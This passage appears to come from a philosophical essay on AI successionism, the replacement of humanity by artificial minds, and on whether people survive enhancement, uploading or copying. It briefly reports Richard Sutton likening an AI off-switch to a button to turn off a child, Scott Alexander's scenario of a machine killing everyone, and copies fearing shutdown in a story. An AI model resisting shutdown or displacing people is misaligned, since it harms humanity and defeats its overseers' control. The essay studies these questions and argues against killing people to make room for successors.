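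That can be a great sacrifice, since many people want children more than almost anything else. Shiller respects their choice, so they would not have to make that sacrifice, but humanity would then shrink only as fast as people volunteered to forgo children.

Ageing is a worse problem for Shiller's argument. The older generation loses little by being replaced because its members are going to die anyway. But a civilisation that can design ageless minds from scratch may also be able to stop people ageing. Its members could then expect to live for centuries, and making room for the new minds would mean giving up most of their lives. Shiller's argument is therefore strongest if becoming posthuman is technically infeasible.

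### The claims of people already here

The objection to killing people, unlike the objection to making them a little sad, doesn't depend on total well-being. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill us all and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He thinks we should stop them if we could do it with a clever trick, because rights to life, liberty and property matter more than who is superior. He says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force.

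Shiller would agree about force, but it isn't clear that his principle rules it out. The principle is that we should help future generations when we would lose *comparatively* little by doing so, and he suggests that the successors might enjoy a perpetual utopia. Almost any loss to eight billion people would be small compared with that. He needs a separate rule against sacrificing people without their consent, much as Goertzel had to add choice to happiness and growth.

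A defender of impersonal value can think the world would be better if better minds replaced us and still accept that nobody may kill people to bring this about, just as one can think a rich man's money would do more good elsewhere and still not steal it. This seems to me the most reasonable form of successionism, and defenders of present people would have little to object to in it.

### Loyalty or prejudice

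Many people would still mind if humanity died out peacefully. According to a *Business Insider* report that Alexander quotes, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 because Musk preferred humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Shiller likewise compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own sex or race. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Matthew Barnett says that AIs will quite likely have moral status, and that anyone who wants to treat them fundamentally differently from humans needs a specific ethical reason other than their being made of silicon.

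Barnett is right about moral status. If an artificial mind can suffer as a child can, its suffering matters just as much. But someone can accept this and still favor humans. A mother who saves her own son from a fire before a stranger's son can still believe that the two boys matter equally.

It is harder to explain why loyalty to humanity is more like loyalty to a family than loyalty to a race. Bernard Williams, in his late essay "The Human Prejudice", imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought the only question left at that point would be which side you were on. Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, says that keeping humanity human is an obvious long-term goal, and one the average person would care about. He may well be right about the average person, but popularity is not a good test of whether a loyalty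 is a prejudice.

G. A. Cohen's defence of conservatism gives a stronger basis for partiality. Cohen argued that we can value a particular thing, and not just the amount of value it contains, so we have some reason to keep it even when we could replace it with something slightly better. People feel this way about old buildings and could feel it about humanity. Shiller says it is hard to see what is valuable in us that cannot be replaced, and Cohen would answer that humanity itself, as a particular thing, cannot be. This gives us a reason to preserve humanity, but a limited one, since Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could justify a loss.

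Partiality can also favour the successors. People who raised, taught and loved artificial minds might feel closer to them than to unknown humans a thousand years from now.

### If the successors felt nothing

Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious. He admits that it is very reasonable to think we could never know whether they are, but points out that this does not change the moral question. Alexander illustrates the stakes with a pessimistic story in which a machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, without feeling anything or caring about art or philosophy. He also asks whether AIs would be separate individuals or something more like a hive mind. A further worry is that competition might favour minds without experience.

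Impersonal sums can, oddly, favour replacing humanity even when its successors are probably not conscious. Suppose that human lives are worth six each, and that successors' lives are worth nine if they are conscious and nothing if they are not. With equal numbers, replacement has the higher expected value only if the chance of consciousness is above two in three. But Shiller expects successors to use resources more efficiently. If the same resources supported ten times as many of them, the chance would need to be only above one in fifteen. Someone who simply maximised expected value should then replace humanity even if there were a 90% chance that the successors would not be conscious, leaving nobody on Earth.

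Few people would take that bet, and a successionist doesn't have to. Because a decision to wait can be reversed and extinction can't, it makes sense to keep humans around while we might still learn more about consciousness. Alexander concludes that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust, and that it won't happen by default.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

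By 2025 the argument had moved from philosophy journals into newspapers. In October the *Wall Street Journal* published an essay by David A. Price about people in AI he called "cheerful apocalyptics". The best known of them was Richard Sutton, who had won the Turing Award that year. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button that could turn a child off. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". However, a person can object to killing all humans without believing that human DNA is sacred.

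Sutton had made a similar point in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), saying that our understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told the magazine that people who wanted this were playing dice with humanity's future, which he thought should be a crime.

Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people who build AI and fear it may be disastrous are under strain, and so will be drawn to stories like successionism, in which they are heroes and the future is good. This may explain why some people believe successionism, but it has no bearing on whether Shiller's premises are true.

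In May 2026 the journalist Sigal Samuel brought the subject to a wider audience with her Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. The subtitle was a call for "a new humanism" before the "AI successionists" win, and the article opened with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, exclaiming that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. On Vox's podcast The Gray Area, she and the host discussed what successionism borrows from old religious ideas about salvation.

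It is hard to tell how many people hold the view. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun attributes "successionist-lite" views to a smaller group of the people she describes, those who are indifferent to AIs running things or even prefer it. Landymore's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, overstates the evidence, since Sutton spoke openly and being at peace with an outcome is different from hoping for it.

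Others want to merge with the successors. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humans could either give rise to digital intelligence and fade away or work out how to merge with it. In May 2026 he wrote that his company wanted to build tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them". Alexander doubts that merging will help much. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing.

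If he is right, the excellent minds of the future may owe little to anyone who tried to become one. Their existence could still be a good outcome, as successionism holds, provided that they were conscious and that nobody was killed to make room for them. But successionism would then give no particular reason to transform people, since building new minds would do just as well. This outcome would also break the promise that draws people to the proposal, which is that they themselves will become better. A woman who enters a clinic expecting to wake up wiser has a complaint if a wiser stranger wakes up in her place, however good the stranger's life is.

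## Whether a mind can keep growing and remain the same person

If a person's mind were changed a little every year, she would never be replaced by a stranger on any particular day, yet after a few centuries the result might be much the same. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* raises this problem even for a future that goes as well as anyone could hope, in which humans become their own successors, treat those who stay unaltered kindly, and can live about as long as the universe lasts. Vinge argues that a mind of fixed capacity cannot live for ever, because within a few millennia it would repeat itself like a loop of tape and hardly seem a person. To live that long, it has to grow. But when it has become great enough and looks back, he asks, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

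He presumably means that a fixed mind would run out of new kinds of thing to think, which was also Yudkowsky's worry. He can't mean that it would run out of states, because even a toy mind built from only 1,000 switches has about 10^301 of them. It could change state a million times a second for the present age of the universe and use only a negligible fraction. Regularly clearing out old memories would let a mind come to the same ideas fresh, but in time it would also clear out everything the person started with. So refusing to grow doesn't protect anyone's identity, because the mind would end up either repeating its past or losing it. Bostrom accepts in a note that an extremely long life would become static or repetitive unless the mind kept growing.

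A being can lack fellow-feeling for its earlier self and still be that self. Vinge also considers how the greater mind would look back on the smaller one, whereas someone deciding whether to change has to look forward. In "The Makropulos Case", Bernard Williams gives two forward-looking conditions for wanting to live for ever. The person who lives on must clearly be the one who now wants to, and the future life must be suitably related to aims the person already has.

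A future life can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a man who lives for his children and his allotment learns that in 600 years he will care only about a branch of mathematics that nobody has invented yet. He may accept that this person will be him and still see nothing to look forward to. Williams elsewhere held that personal identity depends on the body, so he would probably have agreed that the man survives and judged the case mainly by the condition about aims.

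Williams's condition about aims is too strict if it requires people to keep the same particular aims. A girl who wants to be a drummer at fifteen may be a contented vet at fifty. Few people would say that her life had benefited someone else instead of her, because at fifteen she also wanted friends, absorbing work and the chance to find out what she was good at. Broad aims like these could last a very long time, and Bostrom says he can easily think of projects that would take him many hundreds of years. Williams's condition about identity is harder to assess, since philosophers disagree about what makes anyone the same person over time.

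### Three accounts of personal identity

On a *bodily* account, a person lasts as long as a certain physical thing does, usually the living body or enough of its brain. Bodies replace their molecules all the time. Ray Kurzweil, in a passage quoted in *Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008), compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The bodily account therefore requires the organism to continue, but not to keep the same matter.

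On a bodily account of identity, a person can survive slow enhancement of a biological brain. In *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (2008), the philosopher Mark Walker describes roughly the kind of operation this might involve. Surgeons treating Huntington's disease grafted fetal neurons into patients' brains, and when one patient died of something else eighteen months later, an autopsy showed that the new tissue had connected with the old. Walker suggests that surgeons could try similar grafts in healthy people to make them cleverer. If a woman had a small graft every year, a bodily account implies that she would survive however much her mind changed, because she would still be the same organism. It is much less clear what the account implies if machinery replaced her brain. But the account also implies that people survive advanced dementia, and few people who fear dementia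 are comforted by the thought that their bodies will survive it.

On a *psychological* account, a person lasts as long as certain mental relations hold. John Locke's version relied on memory, and Schneider retells an objection that the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made to it in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He grows up to be an officer who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. Later he becomes a general who remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. If memory makes identity, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

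According to a *further-fact* account, identity is something beyond any bodily or mental relation, such as having the same indivisible soul, and it holds completely or not at all. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler held this view, and the philosopher Richard Swinburne holds it now. Weir (2024) observes in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that this view sets no limit in principle to the changes a person could survive, so someone might live through any amount of growth at any speed.

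If the soul is independent of memory, character and behaviour, a posthuman could have all of yours but lack your soul, and no test would detect the difference. Weir doubts that even a superintelligent AI could help, because more computing power won't supply the missing evidence about souls. He also points out that a religious believer can trust God to get her to the next world, whereas a transhumanist has to rely on natural science.

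Hume and the Buddha held that there is no lasting self. If they are right, nobody survives even until tomorrow in the sense people usually hope for, so becoming posthuman can't take that survival away. Goertzel leans this way, and one of his Cosmist principles is that the human self is a construct of the mind, without the fundamental reality it usually seems to have. This view makes becoming posthuman less frightening, but it also weakens the usual reason for wanting it, which is that you will be there to enjoy it.

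### Connectedness, continuity and speed

Derek Parfit's psychological account avoids Reid's objection and is the most relevant to slow growth. Parfit (1973) distinguished *connectedness*, meaning direct links such as memories and intentions, from *continuity*, which needs only a chain of such links. Reid's general does not remember being flogged as a boy, but he is continuous with the boy through the officer. Continuity can also serve as a criterion of identity, because a chain from A to B and another from B to C make a chain from A to C.

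In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit proposed how strong each link in a chain of psychological connections must be for someone to remain the same person. Over any one day, there must be at least half as many connections as hold over an ordinary day in the life of nearly every actual person. The connections must also have the right sort of cause, and the chain must not branch to join one person to two later ones.

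Suppose enhancement replaces 5% of a person's memories, aims and traits each year, affecting old and new ones at the same rate. About 49% of her original ones remain after 14 years, and about 0.6% after 100 years. But she keeps almost all of them from one day to the next, so the chain of day-to-day connections never breaks, and by Parfit's standard she is the same person at the end of the century. Now suppose a faster treatment makes the same total change at an even rate over a few days.

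| Time the change takes | Share of the mind kept each day | Share of the starting self left at the end | Does continuity hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Over 99.9% | 0.6% | Yes |
| 10 days | 60% | 0.6% | Yes |
| 7 days | 48% | 0.6% | No |

The person who takes ten days survives and the person who takes seven does not, although both start out the same and end up with the same mind. Goertzel's question about how much and how fast a mind can change therefore has two answers. Connectedness with the starting self depends entirely on how much the mind has changed, while continuity depends on how fast it changes, so a mind that changes slowly enough can change by any amount and remain continuous with its starting self.

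It is hard to believe that three days could be the difference between life and death. Survival is supposed to be the most important thing, and it would be odd if it depended on a number that a philosopher might just as reasonably have set at 40% or 60%. A defender of the threshold can reply that the line has to be drawn somewhere, just as the law lets people vote at eighteen although nobody thinks they become wise overnight. But we accept an arbitrary voting age because not much depends on it for any one voter.

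Parfit gave two arguments that identity is not what matters. One concerns cases in which the relations between you and a future person hold to some middling degree. He argued that once you know exactly what those relations are, whether that person will be you is a question about how to use a word. The other concerns cases in which one person divides into two. From both, he concluded that people should care about the relations themselves, and may reasonably care less as the relations get weaker.

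On this view, the speed of the change still matters, but the threshold doesn't. Suppose a woman weights each stretch of her future by the share of her present self that will remain in it. If the change takes a hundred years, that century is worth about nineteen full years to her. If the change takes a week and her mind then stays the same for the rest of the century, the century is worth about seven months. The slower change is worth far more to her because she has decades to enjoy the early improvements while she is still much the same person. Taking ten days instead of seven, which decides whether she counts as surviving under the threshold, adds only about half a day.

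The count is crude because it treats all connections alike. Most people would give up a thousand memories of waiting for buses to keep one of their mother's voice. They would also be glad to lose some traits, such as a stammer or a quick temper, and would not think that less of them was left. So a person who had a say in what changed could lose many connections without losing much she cared about.

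### Wanting to survive and being able to

Weir thinks that Parfit's arguments defeat transhumanism in its usual form. People want to become posthuman so that they can live longer and better lives, and he holds that this makes sense only if survival is deep and all-or-nothing, as a further-fact account says. But transhumanists explain how someone could survive the change by saying that a person is a pattern, which can last through great alterations. They therefore need one account of identity to explain why becoming posthuman is worth wanting and a rival account to explain how a person could survive it. Weir is writing about replacing the nervous system with artificial parts, but anyone who relies on psychological continuity to defend slow growth has the same problem.

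The obvious reply is that psychological continuity is worth wanting after all. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone who values cubes but doesn't care about solids with six square faces. When he learns they are the same thing, he should start valuing the solids. Likewise, if survival turns out to be a kind of continuity, we should value that kind of continuity. Weir answers with a collector who prizes amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns it is only violet quartz, he may sensibly care about it less.

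Whether our concern for survival is more like the first man's or the second's is partly a question about people. Many who have stopped believing in souls still look both ways before crossing the road and pay into their pensions, which suggests that a belief in something deep was not what made them care. But Parfit (1982) thought that most of us believe, and nearly all of us are strongly inclined to believe, that questions about our identity must have all-or-nothing answers. If so, a materialist may be saving for old age because of a belief that she officially rejects. She would still have a reason to save, though, if she cared about an old woman who will remember her life and carry out her plans. In ordinary life the body, the memories and the supposed soul stay together, so people don't have to find out which of them they care about. Slow enhancement would separate them, and people might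 then discover that they wanted different things.

In a passage from *Transhumanist Values* that Weir quotes, Bostrom says that preserving personal identity "is not everything", and that we might be satisfied if some parts of ourselves survived and flourished. Weir replies that few people would want this. He adds that people who value continuity for its own sake should choose enhancements that change them as little as possible, so they would not end up very posthuman.

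His advice about small changes follows only for someone who values continuity alone, even if he is right about the numbers. People often accept some loss of continuity for the sake of a better life. An emigrant who starts again in another language at forty gives up jokes, habits and friends, and may still be right to go. Someone who cares about both continuity and a better life could likewise accept a great deal of change, but would want it to come slowly and spare what she loves most.

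### Adding without taking away

The illustration assumed that new parts of the mind replace old ones. Vinge instead imagined that the later being would be everything the original was, "but so much vastly more". Suppose a woman's mind keeps everything it began with and grows by 5% a year. After a century it is about 130 times its original size, and the original makes up less than 1% of it. That share is close to the 0.6% in the earlier case, but here she still has every memory, so by Parfit's measure she is as connected to her earlier self as she could be. Those memories do play a smaller part in her life. If she can recall every day of her youth but rarely has occasion to, she hasn't lost her past, though she may have lost much of her interest in it.

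Bostrom argues that someone could become posthuman and keep their memories, goals and whole personality, whereas Joe Bloggs would lose all of these in becoming Joseph Haydn. The easiest case is an operation that stops ageing overnight and does nothing else. You might worry that the operation would fail and you wouldn't wake up, but you would hardly worry about not waking up if it succeeded. Even the shock of the news need not change who you are. A man on death row remains the same person when a pardon extends his expected remaining life from one day to forty years, a 14,610-fold increase.

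For large changes in thought and feeling Bostrom is more cautious, and lists the conditions under which the case for survival is strongest:

- The change adds or improves capacities and sacrifices none.
- It happens gradually, over a long time.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- The new capacities leave her able to use the old ones from time to time.
- She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
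- She keeps many of her relationships.
- The change fits the story of her life and her idea of herself.

He doesn't think all seven are necessary, and he says we should not hold technology to a stricter standard than we apply to emigration, a new career or a religious conversion.

Some of these conditions have little to do with numerical identity. If someone gave a man a drug that improved his memory without asking him, he would have been wronged, but he would still be the same man, which is why he could complain. Free choice and a coherent life story bear on *narrative identity*, a person's sense of who she is and how the parts of her life fit together. Bostrom has both numerical and narrative identity in mind. Of these conditions, a psychological account of survival needs those about memory, desire and gradual change.

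The conditions also get harder to meet as the change gets larger. A woman who becomes a little cleverer can easily keep her friends and still enjoy an evening of cards. If her mind becomes a hundred times larger, she can keep her old friends only if they have grown too, or if she is willing to spend much of her time being what she now considers extremely simple. She might do this out of loyalty, but if she has to set aside time to exercise her old self, she is already very different from the person she was.

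The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued that no one could remain the same person, in the way that matters for self-interest, for more than about 200 years, because memories and plans could not stretch any further. Bostrom replies that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memory would remove the problem. Both points are fair, and they show that the limit depends on how much a mind retains rather than on a fixed number of years. Enhancement could improve that retention as well as threaten it.

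### Wishing a friend to be a god

Aristotle argued that you cannot wish a friend the greatest good, which is to be a god, for the friend's own sake. The friend would have to remain the same man to benefit, and a god would not be that man, so you would be wishing for him to be replaced by a god.

Walker turns this into an objection to becoming posthuman and considers what it implies for consent. He thinks it better to try radical enhancement on adult volunteers than on embryos, because adults can agree to the risks. He also thinks people have a right to do as they like with their own bodies. But a right to enhance yourself applies only if you survive the change. Otherwise, you can at most consent to your own death and to the use of your body as raw material. The resulting posthuman would be a new person who hadn't consented, just like one grown from an altered embryo.

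Walker's main reply is that Aristotle's case may seem so clear only because we picture the friend turning into a god in an instant. If the friend grew a little wiser every year, and nobody noticed any difference from one day to the next, we would be less inclined to say that he was gone. Walker calls this view *gradualism*, and says that at worst it would slow down the process of becoming posthuman. People could still demand a long series of small upgrades as their right, though not an overnight one.

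Gradualism fits Parfit's account of continuity and shares its weakness. If what matters is how much of a person is left, changing slowly delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The fact that friends notice nothing from day to day is poor evidence that the person has stayed the same, since they wouldn't notice a slow decline either.

Walker isn't sure the change even has to be gradual. He imagines *Homo lamarkian*, a species closely related to ours, whose two-day-old babies turn into adults overnight and wake up knowing their people's language and customs. It would be strange to tell them that they all died in infancy. He adds that caterpillars turn into butterflies, but admits that he is raising questions for further work and has no finished argument.

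The Lamarkian case supports the view that a mind can safely gain things quickly, but this is less than he hopes to show. A two-day-old baby has no plans, hardly any memories and not much character, so the night's growth adds a great deal and overwrites almost nothing. The case would be more relevant to an adult considering enhancement if the Lamarkians changed at forty and lost existing attachments, such as their love for their husbands.

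### Not knowing where the line is

Schneider objects that transhumanists treat a person as a pattern but don't say which changes the pattern can survive. She thinks someone would clearly remain the same person if tiny machines repaired the ordinary wear of ageing, but not if a procedure erased all her childhood memories. Deleting a few bad chess habits may be harmless, but it is less clear whether a person would survive erasing every memory of an unhappy love affair, adding a memory chip to get through law school, or acquiring a bat's sense of echolocation. Becoming superintelligent would probably require many of these intermediate changes, and Schneider says that without a proper account of persons, it may be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide".

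She also argues that no percentage could mark the point at which a gradually altered person becomes a mere replica, since a few cells more or less could not make such a difference. She concludes that something is deeply wrong with the view that people are patterns. This seems too quick. No single hair determines whether a man is bald, yet a man who keeps losing his hair will become bald. Similarly, a person could clearly survive small changes and clearly be replaced after large enough ones, with a stretch in between where neither description is quite right.

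The practical difficulty remains, because someone taking one small step after another gets no warning when she enters that stretch. As a partial remedy, Schneider suggests preferring enhancements that imitate how brains change naturally. People survive learning a language or recovering from a bereavement, so they would presumably survive a treatment that changed the brain in a similar way and to a similar extent. But as she says, this offers little reassurance about an extra sense or a large increase in intelligence, which resemble nothing a brain does naturally.

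### Growing up

Bostrom has an argument that is meant to work whichever account of identity is right. He compares becoming posthuman with growing up, which greatly increased your powers of thought and changed your feelings. If you survived growing up by a given standard of identity, you can also survive becoming posthuman by that standard, provided the change is no more profound. If the standard is so strict that you didn't survive growing up, then failing to survive in that sense is no misfortune, since nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up.

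The generous half of the argument is sound, but it covers only changes no greater than growing up. The strict half has a gap. On a strict psychological standard, you were never a newborn baby, perhaps because the baby had too little memory and purpose to be a person of the relevant kind. In that case, its growth created a person without ending one. But an adult who failed to survive enhancement by the same standard would already have been a person, with plans, debts and family, so someone would be lost. A baby also has no good alternative to growing up, whereas an adult can stay as she is and have a good life.

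A comparison with older children helps Bostrom's case more. A girl of ten has firm opinions, a best friend and a plan to live with horses. By fifty she has forgotten most of that year and given up the plan, and much of her life would have sounded dull or disgusting to her at ten. Something has been lost, and parents sometimes grieve for it a little. But hardly anyone would say that she should have stayed ten, or that the benefits of her middle age went to a different person.

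Growing up, however, ends in an adult who stays much the same for decades, long enough to raise a family or finish a large piece of work. Vinge's mind would never settle. Unless identity lies in the body or the soul, a mind that replaces its contents forever will eventually fail any test based on how much of the original remains, though this could take a long time. If 1% of what remained were replaced each year, half of the original self would be left after 69 years and about 5% after 300. A woman offered three centuries of improvement at that rate would have little reason to refuse it over what might become of her thousands of years later.

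## Whether a person survives uploading, copying or merging

Slow enhancement keeps one brain working throughout, so only one being could be the person who began it. But many versions of the proposal have people leave biology altogether. Chalmers thinks people will probably have to do this in the long run if they want to match the speed and capacity of machines. Once a mind runs on a computer, someone can copy it or merge it with another, and it becomes much harder to say which mind, if any, is the original person.

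### Three ways to upload someone

In *destructive uploading*, technicians might freeze a brain, slice it layer by layer, and record the neurons in each layer and how they connect. They would then load the record into a computer model that behaves as the neurons did. In *nondestructive uploading*, a scanner would read a living brain in similar detail without harming it, so the original person would live on alongside the upload. No such scanner exists. In *gradual uploading*, tiny machines would enter the brain and attach to neurons. Each machine would learn how its neuron behaves, take over its work and move on to another, until nothing biological was left.

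Chalmers separates two questions about the result: whether the upload is conscious, and whether it is the same person. A twin whose brain exactly matched yours would have experiences just like yours, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not save you. A person deciding whether to upload needs both answers to be yes. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the upload would be conscious, and a 60% chance that a conscious upload would be her, then her chance of surviving is only 42%. (The numbers are invented.)

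### Whether the upload would be conscious

Nobody knows how brains produce experience, so inspecting a computer can't settle whether an upload running on it would be conscious. Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers, a functionalist in this sense, admits that we have no idea how silicon could be conscious, but points out that we have no idea how neurons could be either.

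His main argument starts from the gradual replacement of neurons with artificial parts. If each part responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did, the patient will behave just as she would have otherwise, and will say she feels fine. By the end, one of three things must have happened to her consciousness.

1. *It vanished suddenly.* Replacing one particular part must then have switched it off. We can divide that part into smaller ones and ask again, until a single neuron, or a piece of one, makes the difference between a full mental life and none. Chalmers thinks this extremely unlikely.
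2. *It faded.* Halfway through, she might have seen only in black and white while insisting that the sunset was as red as ever. She would have been badly wrong about her own experience, although her brain was working as well as before.
3. *It stayed.* Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible.

He concludes that any system with the same causal organisation as a conscious brain has the same kind of experience. Some other properties depend on more than causal organisation. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, for example, although a simulated computer is a computer.

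A biological theorist can argue that consciousness, like wetness, depends on what a thing is made of. She can also say that if artificial parts replace a patient's brain, his cheerful reports are worthless as evidence, because engineers designed the parts to produce them whether or not he still felt anything. John Searle, a well-known critic of machine consciousness, imagined this from the patient's point of view in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). The patient loses his sight and tries to tell the doctors, but he hears his own voice say that he can see well.

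Searle's story doesn't explain what produces the patient's thought "I'm going blind", since every part of his brain is doing exactly what it would do if he could see. The objector would do better to say that the patient notices nothing. Something like this does happen to some people blinded by brain damage, who insist that they can see. Chalmers could reply that those patients have damaged brains, whereas a half-replaced brain works perfectly. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that fading would be very odd, which doesn't rule it out, since consciousness is already odd.

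The argument also assumes that artificial parts can duplicate everything relevant that neurons do, as Chalmers acknowledges. He expects the dispute to fade once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. He is probably right that people would come to accept this assumption, but they would accept it even if it were false, because their friends and relatives would behave the same way in either case.

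### The copy and the original

Chalmers gives two arguments about the second question, with opposite conclusions. The first is that an upload is not the original person. Suppose a clinic uploads a man called Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and should keep Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is someone else who remembers being Dave. If the clinic had destroyed Dave's brain while uploading him, DigiDave would be just the same. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could make him Dave.

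The second argument is that an upload can be the original person. Suppose the clinic replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. He is surely still Dave after the first month, and no later month changes him more than that one did. If he survives every step, the fully uploaded person is Dave. Someone might deny that Dave would survive a 1% replacement, but the clinic could take smaller steps, and they would eventually have to say that replacing one neuron could kill him.

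The clinic could also work faster. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, and then minutes or seconds. At the extreme, the clinic replaces the whole brain at once. But that is destructive uploading, which the first argument implies is death.

At least one argument fails. An optimist might reject the first by adopting a *closest-continuer* theory, which says that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave were dead. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to a different body in another room, which many people find unacceptable. Chalmers thinks the optimist would do better to say that Dave has divided and survives as both.

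A pessimist might reply to the second argument that survival comes in degrees, so Dave dies a little each month. But then the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains may be slowly killing all of us. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is to accept gradual uploading and reject only the final step to replacing everything at once, because the intermediate stages may be what preserves Dave's identity. Similarly, a ship seems to remain the same ship if its owners replace its planks one at a time, but a replica built from scratch doesn't seem to be that ship.

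The ship of Theseus also raises a problem for gradual uploading. Thomas Hobbes imagined someone who kept the old planks and put them back together in the same order. Suppose the clinic likewise saves each of Dave's neurons, and a surgeon later reassembles them into a working brain. The upload has an unbroken history, but the rebuilt brain has all of Dave's original cells. Gradual uploading therefore leaves a single candidate for being Dave only if nobody saves the neurons, and it would be strange if his survival depended on that.

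### Why gradual uploading seems safest

Chalmers leans towards optimism about surviving destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. He is fairly confident that people could survive gradual uploading, mainly because they could stay conscious throughout. If replacing one neuron does not interrupt a person's stream of consciousness, a single stream runs from the beginning of the process to the end, and Chalmers thinks it is then very hard to deny that the same person is there at both ends.

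He reaches a similar verdict on the further-fact view of survival and on what he calls the deflationary view, which, like Hume's, denies that there is any such fact.

| Method | If there is a further fact | If there is no further fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Probably survival | Close to as good as ordinary survival |
| Destructive | Unclear | Reasonably close to as good |
| Rebuilding someone from records | Unclear | Reasonably close to as good |

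Gradual uploading is at least as good as the alternatives in both columns, so someone who cannot decide between the two views should still prefer it. But the table omits the view that a person is a living organism, which dies when its last neuron is replaced, however slowly that happens. The argument from an unbroken stream of consciousness also assumes that artificial parts can sustain consciousness. If biological theories of consciousness are right, the stream stops at some point during the replacement, even if the process is gradual.

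Rebuilding someone from records is a last resort for people who die before better methods are available. A superintelligence might reconstruct them from old brain scans, videos, letters and other people's memories. Chalmers says his strategy is to write about uploading, in the hope that our successors will rebuild him to prove him wrong.

A person's writings may not contain enough information to reconstruct the person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) considers a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. A diary contains far less information than its writer's brain. A superintelligence would have more information to work with, but it might still produce only a very good impersonator.

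### One person and two equal copies

BioDave has an advantage over DigiDave because he still has Dave's body. Suppose instead that a hospital scans a woman called Ruth, destroying her brain, and starts two identical uploads at the same moment, so that neither has an advantage over the other. Both remember her life and expect to go home to her husband.

One answer is that neither upload is Ruth. They cannot both be her, because they are two individuals, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. But if Ruth would have survived had the hospital started only one upload, this answer implies that the technician who switches on the second computer kills her, although he does nothing to the first, which is hard to believe.

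A second answer is that both uploads are Ruth. The psychiatrist Michael Cerullo defends a version of this in "Uploading and Branching Identity" (2015), arguing that one person can continue along several branches. On his view, the two uploads diverge as soon as their experiences differ, but each is a continuation of her. The drawback is that "being the same person" no longer works like ordinary identity, since two things that are each identical to Ruth would have to be identical to each other. Chalmers suggests avoiding this problem by saying that she survives as both without being identical to either, much as a worm might split into two.

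Parfit gives a third answer, that the question of identity does not matter. Ruth has the psychological links worth caring about with both uploads, so she should regard making two uploads as about as good as making one.

The second and third answers have much the same practical consequences for Ruth. Suppose she learns that one upload will have ten years of pain and the other ten years of pleasure. If neither is Ruth, she has no more selfish reason to prevent the pain than if it were a stranger's. If she continues as both, or is linked to both in the way that matters, she has a strong selfish reason to prevent it. Most people in her position would probably be frightened, and knowing that the other upload would be happy would not calm them much.

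If a woman is uploaded twice, none of the answers about whether she survives settles which upload should live with her husband. The two uploads can divide her savings more easily than her marriage, and it is unclear whether both should go to prison for a crime she committed before uploading. A society with many copies would need rules for such cases, and philosophers' accounts of identity may not supply them.

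In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object. A person could then have many instances, as a book can have many copies. He objects that the leading theories of identity treat minds as particular things, and that Chalmers defends uploading without treating minds as abstract.

The comparison with books explains how a copy could be as good as an original, but it makes deletion seem too harmless. Burning a copy of *Emma* leaves the novel unharmed, but if someone deletes one of the two Ruths after ten years, she loses ten years of memories and everything she was looking forward to. A person is in this way more like a particular copy than like a novel. This is a greater difficulty for destructive uploading than for gradual uploading, which need not move a mind from one place to another. A particular thing can remain the same thing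 when it gets new parts, as the ship does.

### Two people in one mind

Deleting a copy would be less of a loss if its memories could return to the original. In Richard Ngo's short story *The Gentle Romance* (2025), a programmer who gradually becomes posthuman runs copies of parts of his mind on distant computers, and worries that they may fear being shut down. He then gets an implant that writes their memories into his brain, after which having a copy feels more like doing two things at once.

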